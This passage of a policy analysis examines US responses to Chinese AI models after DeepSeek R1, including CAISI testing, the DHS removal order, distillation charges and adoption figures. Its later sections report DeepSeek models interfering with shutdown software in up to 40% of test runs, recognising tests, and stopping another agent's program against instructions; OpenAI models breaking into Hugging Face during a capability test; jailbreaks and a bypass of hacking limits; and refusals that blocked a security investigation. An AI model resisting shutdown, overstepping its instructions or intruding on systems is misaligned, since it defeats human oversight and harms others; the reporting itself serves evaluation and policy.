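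The committee did not recommend a ban on Chinese models. Its first recommendation was to expand and better enforce export controls and to "address risks from PRC [People's Republic of China] AI models". Its second was to prepare for sudden advances in AI. Treating R1 as a security problem was therefore partly a new argument for chip controls. At the top of its summary, the committee quoted an anonymous American AI executive who put the US lead at about three months, not the 18 that some in the industry claimed.

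### Testing Chinese models becomes CAISI's job

The government apparently had its own test results by the time the committee published its report. A former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department wrote in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the Commerce Department's testing unit examined R1 within a week of its release, and that the results stayed inside the government for months because the department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. This is one person's recollection in an article arguing for faster testing, but it fits the public dates, since CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek more than eight months after R1 appeared. If the account is right, governors and members of Congress were debating DeepSeek without the government's best evidence.

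In June 2025 Lutnick's department gave the unit its present name, CAISI, and told it to assess foreign rivals' AI systems as well as American ones, including any back doors and covert foreign influence. In July Reuters reported that the State and Commerce Departments were also checking Chinese models for censorship. Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* describes an official memo about these tests. Officials asked R1, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and other models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese models were more likely than American ones to repeat Beijing's positions, such as its claims in the South China Sea, and newer versions showed more signs of censorship.

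Two weeks later the AI Action Plan assigned this task to CAISI and directed it to publish evaluations "as appropriate", which allowed officials to withhold the results.

R1 probably changed the institute's purpose. R1 was one of the first models officials tested, and little of the institute's earlier published work concerned Chinese models. Another explanation is that an administration suspicious of "AI safety" needed a new purpose for an office it had inherited from Biden. The two are compatible, since testing models from DeepSeek, a Chinese rival that R1 had made famous, let the institute keep its staff and methods without burdening American companies.

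### The halt on published evaluations

In June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story. The officials, who included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, were worried that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing models internally.

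Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He argued that CAISI's published findings on DeepSeek had helped researchers and businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms", and he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). This is a clear Republican version of the argument that AI safety helps the United States compete with China, since Budd wanted the government to test models publicly to strengthen American companies against Chinese ones.

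CAISI was also losing its leaders. In April the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, temporarily took charge.

Despite the halt on publication, CAISI published its joint test of Kimi K3 with the British AI Security Institute in July, but it stopped publishing results on censorship. On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, asked Lutnick why. His letter (House Select Committee on China Democrats, 2026) cited reports that the White House had forced out Fall as well as Burns and had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments. Khanna also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda,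 and gave Lutnick until 1 September to reply.

The worry about Mythos explains why officials might hide the results of hacking tests, which could tell an attacker which model to use, but not why they would hide a score for agreement with Party propaganda. Without the missing scores, nobody outside the government can check claims like the former State Department official's, that Chinese models were becoming more aligned with the Party with every release. In the results CAISI did publish, Kimi K2 Thinking, when answering in Chinese, agreed with the Party's claims about as often as R1-0528, a model six months older.

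The halt also weakened the standards version of the safety argument, because foreign governments can't adopt an American assessment they aren't allowed to see. The official pointed out that Britain's institute, the most respected body of its kind, had not published a separate assessment of any Chinese model before Kimi K3. CAISI had been doing most of this work, and the official thought $60 million a year would be enough to do it regularly.

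### Restrictions that officials considered and dropped

The administration had several chances to restrict Chinese models in the wider economy. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, published in July 2026, lists four proposals from anonymous sources:

| Proposal | Who considered it | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List | Commerce Department, 2025 | Cut them off from American business without a licence |
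| Publish a security advisory on Chinese laboratories | National Security Agency and the national cyber director's office, 2025 | Discourage companies from using their models |
| Make companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches | White House | Make hosting too risky for most providers |
| Use supply-chain powers against Chinese open-weight models | Commerce Department, summer 2025 | Restrict their use in the United States |

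Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. This is the deregulation reading defeating the security reading inside the same administration.

The Entity List would have been a poor way to limit Chinese models. It covers what Americans send to a listed company, and someone who downloads published weights sends the company nothing. The US government had already put Z.ai on the list, yet the former State Department official noted that two American coding tools, Cursor and Windsurf, had incorporated its models. The liability proposal would have done more, because it targeted the American cloud companies through which many customers use these models.

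Kimi K3 revived the debate in July 2026, after some opponents of restrictions had left the White House. Sacks, by then an outside adviser, posted that the leading closed laboratories were already a "duopoly" by revenue and "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". One Axios source claimed that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration a new idea for banning open-source models.

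Sacks had a good argument that restrictions would benefit OpenAI and Anthropic, because many American companies that lost access to cheap Chinese models would have to buy from them. American open-weight models exist, including Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron, but even the House committees that wanted restrictions found that none matched the Chinese models on price and performance. His claim about motives is weaker, because it rests on anonymous accounts and Amodei had called open weights mostly a "red herring" in 2025. Even if the companies stood to gain from restrictions, they could still be right about the risks. Sacks's objection applies best to rules that cover private buyers, since keeping Chinese models out of government offices would barely change the market.

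Other opponents doubted that a ban could work. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it, so a ban would mostly stop the company from adopting later models. Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips these models run on, thought excellent open models should be used.

The former State Department official accepted that a ban would fail and proposed that the government start by testing Chinese models and publishing the results. It would then turn the tests into standards for all models, foreign or American, and use those standards to decide which restrictions to impose through the Commerce Department's powers over foreign information technology. The department used these powers in June 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, regardless of how well it worked, because Russian law could force the company to cooperate with the intelligence services. In January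 2025 it used them to define a category of technology, connected vehicles, and bar Chinese and Russian suppliers from it.

A Kaspersky-style ban doesn't need safety tests, because it depends only on where a company is based. The official preferred the second approach, which would use tests to decide which models and uses to restrict. This would tie restrictions to safety, but it might also clear some Chinese models. The official claimed that no Chinese model would come close to passing, though GLM-5.2 had already resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried. The plan also depended on the published evaluations that the White House had just halted.

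### The removal order of July 2026

While the broader proposals stalled, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The signed order is dated 24 July 2026, though CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives 26 June. The order became public only in October, when DHS published a notice in the Federal Register.

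Mullin used a 2018 supply-chain security law that lets the department exclude a supplier when a council of federal agencies recommends it. The order is broader than the 2025 device bans because it also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies could ask for an exception within 60 days of the order, and the department must review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). If the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended four weeks before the notice appeared.

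The order does not bind private companies in general, but many of them sell to the government. The law firm Wiley explains in *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (Legal 500, 2026) that contractors whose contracts include the relevant clause must check whether they or their subcontractors supplied DeepSeek products or used them in the work, and report any they find within three business days. Identifying these products may be difficult because DeepSeek published versions of other companies' open models that it had trained on R1's answers. The wording does not make clear how distantly a model can be derived from R1 and still count.

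Mullin's reasons for the order fit DeepSeek's own service better than its weights. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) lists servers in China, the collection of personal data, and prompts that could give Chinese intelligence useful information. None of these applies to an American product that runs the weights on American machines. The only reason that would cover such a product was his claim that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which he supported with research on DeepSeek's iPhone app. CAISI's hijacking results would have been better evidence.

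R1 probably led to this order, despite the 18-month delay. The order named DeepSeek, and its footnotes cited a report by the House select committee, which had investigated the company after R1. A general worry about Chinese AI explains the order less well, because Mullin named no other Chinese developer. By July 2026 Moonshot and Z.ai had models at least as worrying as DeepSeek's, and Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. An official who started from the risks of Chinese models would have named more companies. Most likely, Mullin named only DeepSeek because R1 had made it the best-known Chinese AI company, and the order took 18 months because the supply-chain review was slow.

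Moolenaar welcomed the order as a "commonsense AI guardrail" and said his bill would extend it to all foreign adversaries' models (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security.

### The distillation charge

The administration's main complaint became that Chinese developers had copied American models. In April 2026 Kratsios accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale", and the State Department began raising the matter with other governments. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction companies that unlawfully distilled American models. Kratsios also claimed that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3.

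On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. It was another form of the security advisory that officials had shelved a year earlier, in 2025, this time about theft.

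The reported volume works out at roughly a thousand tokens per exchange. It is large enough to matter, since DeepSeek had needed only 800,000 sample answers from R1 to turn other companies' models into reasoning models. It would also have been cheap, because OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1 in early 2025, or $60,000 for a billion.

But the total covers six companies and almost two years, so it doesn't show what DeepSeek took before it released R1. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, and DeepSeek says R1-Zero learned to reason without worked solutions, so distillation may have helped V3 more than it helped the reasoning training that made R1 famous. The agencies' figures make the House committee's April 2025 charge more plausible, but they don't show how much R1 depended on American models.

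Even if the charge is true, it gives no reason to think that Chinese models are dangerous to use. A customer who runs Kimi K3 would be no less secure because Moonshot had copied Anthropic. The charge does support penalties on the developers. It also supports better security at American companies, because the lead version of the safety argument depends on their stopping rivals from harvesting their outputs. By late November the administration had imposed no penalty for distillation. A Reuters article, published in The Straits Times as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, reported that officials had stopped short of punishing Chinese AI companies.

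### Disclosure, and the House report of November 2026

The same article described a milder plan. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, which runs its customer service agent partly on Alibaba's Qwen, would be one of them. Officials hoped to shame companies into switching without angering industry or Beijing, and the Nvidia scandal had increased the pressure on them to do something about China. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Disclosure would tell customers which companies use Chinese models, which they often can't find out for themselves. But the former State Department official had already dismissed such labels as meaningless unless the government also published tests, because a label doesn't show how a model behaves, only where it comes from.

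On 20 November Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, published the results of an investigation they had begun in April into Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and Moolenaar's committee compared Chinese models with Huawei equipment, which small American phone companies kept buying after a warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen thought models would be harder to remove, since anyone can download one, rename it and build it into another product.

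They made 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Report urges prohibitions in government systems* describes the main proposals:

| Aim | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Limit use | Ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work; remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure; stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them |
| Trace use | Set standards for identifying a model's origin; create an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product |
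| Find and report threats | Share intelligence on AI threats; improve federal testing of foreign models; have CISA coordinate incident reports; set up an independent board to investigate serious cases |
| Punish copying | Act against unauthorised distillation; examine sales of American training data to Chinese laboratories |
| Compete | Start a national effort to build American open-weight models; make American technology easier to get abroad; agree on standards with allies |

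The chairmen did not establish that any of the three companies had suffered a cyberattack or a data leak because of a Chinese model. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), a column first published by Lawfare, the security writer Tom Uren called their account of the risks "a bit handwavy". The chairmen had warned that ordinary evaluations might miss flaws in Chinese models, and Uren thought this was probably true of any AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it treats whatever a model produces as untrusted and checks model files before use, which are sensible precautions for American models too.

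The chairmen had stronger evidence about criminals. They cited reports that an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks in late September and early October had used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. They also reported that a new Z.ai model could build complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Both are serious, but removing Chinese models from American companies would not have stopped the bank attacker, who could download the weights like anyone else. Fixing software flaws faster and adopting the proposals for sharing threat intelligence would help more.

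The comparison with Huawei is also weaker for open weights. A phone company with Huawei equipment depends on Huawei for parts and updates, but a company that has downloaded Kimi K2.5 can run it for as long as it likes, even if Moonshot refuses to sell it anything else. Customers could still come to depend on Chinese developers for new versions. Kimi K3's licence requires businesses that offer the model as a service and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's best models. A customer that lost access to new versions could keep using the ones it had already downloaded.

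Uren thought the best recommendation was to build American open-weight models. This would address the complaint Sacks made in July by giving companies an alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic, and it would work even if the security risks turned out to be small.

R1 played a small part in these later proposals. The investigation began 15 months after R1's release and centred on companies that had adopted newer models from Alibaba and Moonshot. The chairmen's main precedent was Huawei, and most of the urgency came from Kimi K3 and the distillation charge. DeepSeek had shown that a Chinese open-weight model could become popular in the United States, but by late 2026 officials who wanted wider limits could make their case without mentioning R1.

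None of the 12 recommendations had become law by the end of November. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, and Khanna would be the obvious choice to lead the China committee if the new House renews it. In August he had complained to Lutnick about tests the government was no longer publishing.

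## Did weak safeguards cost DeepSeek users?

Before R1, Raimondo had claimed that safety breeds trust and that trust speeds adoption. DeepSeek is a rough test of this claim, because researchers began publishing its models' flaws within weeks of R1's release and customers had plenty of alternatives. By most counts, use of its models grew afterward.

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack and jailbreak, and that downloads of them from model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January, according to NIST. That roughly elevenfold increase was from a low base, since few people outside China had heard of the company before R1. Ticong reported CAISI's finding that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. That was about 25% more than the American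 open-weight model in the comparison had received in its first month.

### What the figures count

Download counts are a rough measure of use, because one copy may serve millions of customers or sit unused on a laptop, and an automated system may fetch the same model many times. According to CAISI, a month after its release the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. In its first month, gpt-oss therefore had more than twice as many downloads as R1. But V3.1 did better than gpt-oss on queries. Size probably explains part of this difference, because the smaller version of gpt-oss runs on a good home computer, while most people who want DeepSeek's large models have to use somebody else's servers.

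Later reports mostly count tokens, and software agents push that count up. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Is Earning Agentic Token Share* estimates that agents use about 15 times as many tokens per request as people do. Tokens also say little about money. In June 2026 the cheapest host on OpenRouter charged $0.09 per million input tokens and $0.18 per million output tokens for V4 Flash, the smaller V4 model, against $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5. Suppose a company gives each model ten million tokens to read and gets one million back:

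V4 Flash: 10 × $0.09 + 1 × $0.18 = $1.08

GPT-5.5: 10 × $5 + 1 × $30 = $80

The two models would have equal shares of the company's tokens, but OpenAI would receive about 99% of its spending. Something like this happened at Vercel, an American company that also routes requests to many models. In May 2026, DeepSeek had 17% of Vercel's tokens but only a small share of the cost, according to Plushcap's summary of Vercel's data, *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend*.

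Chinese models processed at least half of the tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 5 to 11 October. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* reported that they took the first five places and processed 86.74 trillion tokens, against 18.97 trillion for American models. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash alone processed 41 trillion. But the two national totals add up to only 61% of the 172 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handled that week. They seem to cover just the nine most popular models, as the November figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) do. If American models had processed all the rest, the two countries would have been almost level, at 86.7 trillion and 85.3 trillion. The data therefore do not show that Chinese models had four or five times as much traffic as American ones.

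OpenRouter also covers only part of the market. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, which analysed a year of OpenRouter data, notes that many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a large cloud provider. This is probably why OpenAI never ranked first on OpenRouter in any month. OpenRouter makes it easy to switch models, so it attracts customers who care about price. Free offers inflate the totals only modestly, since JDN calculated that free Chinese models made up about 10% of the traffic.

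### Use before and after the bad news

DeepSeek's position on OpenRouter weakened after CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, as would be expected if published flaws drove customers away. According to JDN, DeepSeek was among the top three developers in the summer of 2025 and had fallen to seventh by March 2026. But OpenRouter attributes the decline to competition from closed models above DeepSeek and other open models below it, at a time when agents were beginning to generate most of the traffic. DeepSeek's older models were not good enough for that work.

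The recovery fits this explanation better than it fits a loss of trust. DeepSeek's share of OpenRouter's tokens had dropped to 5% in the spring, but it reached 18% by June after the company released V4 in April 2026. Hobbyists sent DeepSeek nearly a third of their tokens, and large organisations also used it far more than in January. Nobody had shown by then that V4 was safer. Later tests found that the April version of V4 Pro had much weaker safeguards than the version released in August. However, most of the agents' traffic went to V4 Flash, which those tests did not cover.

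DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash-1017 on 17 October, and within a week it was the most-used model on OpenRouter, with 33.6 trillion tokens. On 27 October Geo News (2026) carried Reuters' report that a Chinese safety group had found the model disabling software meant to shut it down. DeepSeek's models still held the first two places on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November, for the fifth week in a row. Customers did not visibly leave after the report, though many had probably not read it, and a company that has built a product on a model doesn't replace it in a month.

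### Companies with something to lose

The trust version of the safety argument mainly concerns customers with something at stake, and a marketplace ranking doesn't distinguish them from other users. The companies that the House chairmen investigated are better evidence. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service. Anysphere built Composer 2, the model in its Cursor coding tool, on a version of Moonshot's Kimi. DoorDash's co-founder said that the company routes some tasks in an internal system through Kimi, according to The Straits Times.

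All three have reputations to protect, but none of these examples involves DeepSeek. They are evidence that a Chinese origin does not put off every large American company. They are weaker evidence about safeguards, because a company could have picked Qwen or Kimi because it was worried about DeepSeek's test results.

Cursor's reputation suffered somewhat when it drew criticism in March 2026 for using Kimi. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, gives this as an example of the backlash that other companies fear.

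### Price and the freedom to host

The simplest reason the flaws may not have deterred buyers is price. A company that saves most of its bill by choosing V4 Flash over GPT-5.5 can spend some of the savings on filters and human checks. That comparison overstates DeepSeek's price advantage, because GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model and CAISI found in 2025 that a small American model completed equivalent tasks for less than V3.1 did. The advantage is clearest for customers who would otherwise pay for a better model than they need.

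VentureBeat's *How DeepSeek's radical architecture is shattering Silicon Valley's token moat* cites a survey of 65 people at American software, finance and healthcare organisations. The share who chose models mainly on cost rose from 25.4% in January 2026 to 36.7% in March, second only to performance. The rise amounts to about seven people, so it could be chance. Safety could also still matter to these buyers, because they may reject any model that fails a security check and then choose among the others on performance and price.

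Price cannot fully explain DeepSeek's lead. Reuters' *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) reported that the company raised its prices for V4 Pro and V4 Flash in August. Its models still led the ranking two months later.

Most government bans on DeepSeek arose from the worry that it would send users' data to China. Because the weights are open, customers can avoid this by running the model themselves or renting it from an American host. Nvidia, for example, offers the August version of V4 Pro on its own platform and describes it as ready for commercial use (NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*). SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief* found in 2025 that use of R1 and V3 on other companies' servers had grown nearly twentyfold since R1's release, while DeepSeek's own share of the tokens served fell every month.

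SemiAnalysis attributed that pattern to the trade-offs each host makes between price, speed and other qualities, although it looks like distrust of DeepSeek's own service. Either way, using another host solves only part of the problem, because it does not make an agent harder to hijack.

### Does the censorship come along?

Customers can also use DeepSeek's output to train a different model. CTGT, a San Francisco company that studies how AI models work, tested whether such a model inherits DeepSeek's censorship. It took gpt-oss-120B, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models, and trained it on V4 Flash's answers to financial problems. It then asked the models 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. AI models from four American companies judged the answers.

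In Albergotti's example, a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but the model trained on its output answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Across the test, DeepSeek's answers to sensitive questions differed from what CTGT expected by seven standard deviations, a very large gap. The new model answered like the American model it had started from, according to a summary by CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla (cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*).

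This result doesn't show that derived models in general lose the censorship. The model began as an American one and was trained on finance, so it was unlikely to pick up DeepSeek's views on Tiananmen Square. CTGT did not test a model made by retraining DeepSeek's own weights, which already contain the censorship. It tested one pairing and could not explain why nothing carried over. The finding is still useful to a bank that wants DeepSeek's skill with numbers but would otherwise worry about how the new model describes, say, the Chinese property market. CTGT sells customised models to such firms, though it says that those it ships don't use Chinese models.

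Derived models can also lose protections that customers want. In February 2025 LatticeFlow, a company that checks AI systems, examined two smaller models that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers. The two DeepSeek models ranked lowest for cybersecurity in a test based on the European Union's AI Act, and were significantly more biased than the models they came from. LatticeFlow's chief executive, Petar Tsankov, told the trade publication Capacity that the original models had learned to be secure but "forgot" during further training. Anyone who retrains a model therefore has to test its safeguards again, even if the original passed.

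### When American safeguards lost a customer

Hugging Face gave opponents of safeguards their favourite example in July 2026, after an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading models through commercial services. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

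Hugging Face does not call the blocked models American, but *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that its security team had tried a model from one of the leading American companies. The popular version of the story is therefore broadly right, though the Chinese model was not DeepSeek's. Sacks cited the case as proof that limits on American models were "only making ourselves less competitive". Hugging Face concluded more modestly that defenders should have a model ready on their own machines before an attack. It added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

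Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, went further, telling Forlini that closed models were dangerous to rely on during an attack. The attack turned out to come from OpenAI's own models, which had broken in during a test of their abilities (OpenAI 2026). Whatever the episode shows about refusals, it is a poor argument for lighter controls on American developers.

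Hugging Face's difficulty weakens the trust argument in one respect, because a customer could sensibly want a model that is hard to hijack but readily helps with hacking. Resistance to hijacking protects the customer, while refusals mainly protect other people and can hurt the customer when they are mistaken. An agent that reads 17,000 records left by an attacker could easily come across planted instructions, so a security team would have good reason to care about hijacking. GLM-5.2 had resisted every publicly known hijacking attack in CAISI's test, though Hugging Face did not give this as a reason for choosing it.

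### The customers who stayed away

DeepSeek's clearest losses were government users. The United States, Australia and Czechia have restricted DeepSeek on official systems, as ynet's *גם בסין מתחילים לדאוג* notes. The American bans came before the published safety tests, and officials would probably have acted the same way even if R1 had refused every harmful request.

Regulated companies are a better test because they can choose. Gorlla told Albergotti that people in these industries are "stuck in paralysis" over Chinese models, because they ask their superiors for approval and nothing happens. He said one of their fears is inherited censorship, which is a concern about the model's quality. Albergotti adds that they fear a backlash, which is mostly about the model's Chinese origin. Gorlla's account fits the trust argument, but he is only one supplier, and his account doesn't show how many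 firms would buy if the models tested better.

The clearest example of a developer losing customers because of poor safeguards involves an American company. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's limits on hacking tasks. Sales stopped because the government blocked them, not because customers had lost trust. The government could do this because Anthropic keeps its models on servers the company controls. DeepSeek could not lose customers this way over its weaker safeguards, because its weights are already public.

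### DeepSeek pays for a safety test

In late 2026 two Chinese groups published tests of DeepSeek's models. One of them, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1-Flash-1017 without money or special access from DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Fangcun found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions. But in one long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere with that program.

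DeepSeek commissioned the other test from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, which published the results on 26 November. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of human control. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia found that the model was much safer than the April version and that its dangerous abilities were below those of the strongest closed and open-weight models.

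Both groups tested whether an agent would interfere with software meant to shut it down:

| Tester | Model | Condition | Interfered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fangcun AI | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Warning that shutdown was imminent | 39% |
| Fangcun AI | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Instruction to allow shutdown | 2% |
| Concordia AI | V4 Pro 0813 | No added guardrails | 40% |
| Concordia AI | V4 Pro 0813 | With guardrails | 12% |

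The 39% and 40% come from different models and tests, so their closeness means little. The drop to 2% matters to customers because they can get most of the protection by adding an instruction. Both groups warned that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested, so behaviour in ordinary use could be better or worse.

Concordia's jailbreak results matter more to most buyers. Attackers who adapted their methods cut V4 Pro's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails restored between 18 and 47 points. With guardrails on, V4 Pro did as well as comparable open-weight models or better, but people who download the weights and add no guardrails don't get that protection.

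DeepSeek's decision to commission such a test suggests that it now sees some value in being able to cite one. Other Chinese developers do too. Tencent worked with Fangcun and the Israeli-American firm Alice on its Hy4 model, and Z.ai worked with Concordia in September, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. Concordia's head of safety, Cheng Yuan, said outside assessors help raise confidence in the results. If Chinese companies compete on safety, an American advantage in it will be harder to keep.

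Customers may not have been the main audience, though. DeepSeek was raising money and expanding in 2026, and investors may have wanted an outside opinion. The Chinese government had also become more worried, and earlier in November it warned that the most advanced models showed signs of escaping human control, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026). As a Chinese company, DeepSeek has reason to take that warning seriously even if no customer asks about shutdown tests.

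The timing also counts against a purely commercial motive, because a company using safety to attract customers would publish the test with the model. DeepSeek released this version of V4 Pro in August, at first without any obvious announcement page (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*). Concordia's assessment came out 15 weeks later, after most interested customers had made their choice.

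### What a clean test would need

DeepSeek differs from its American rivals in price, ability, openness and nationality as well as safety, so its success does not show the effect of any one of these. Comparing R1 with Huawei's modified version, which Huawei claims blocks nearly all common threats, comes close to isolating safety, because the two models share a country and most of their abilities. If banks outside China chose Huawei's version over the original at the same price, that would support the trust argument, though Huawei's own reputation would make the result harder to interpret.

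A marketplace such as OpenRouter could run a better test. It could offer one model from one host at one price, with and without strong guardrails, and show independent safety scores to a random half of its customers. The effect of the information would be:

effect = change in spending on the safer version by customers who saw the scores − the same change among customers who did not

Random assignment matters because customers who look up safety scores themselves probably already care more about safety. Spending is a better measure than tokens, and the test should last long enough for companies to renew contracts. Results for hobbyists should be separate from those for banks and hospitals, since the trust argument supports no strong prediction about people who use a chatbot for role-play.

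The scores would also have to measure resistance to hijacking separately from refusal of harmful requests. A bank might well pay more for a model that won't leak its login codes but not for one that won't explain how to make a weapon. In that case buyers would pay extra only for safeguards that protect them, and governments would still have to require the others.
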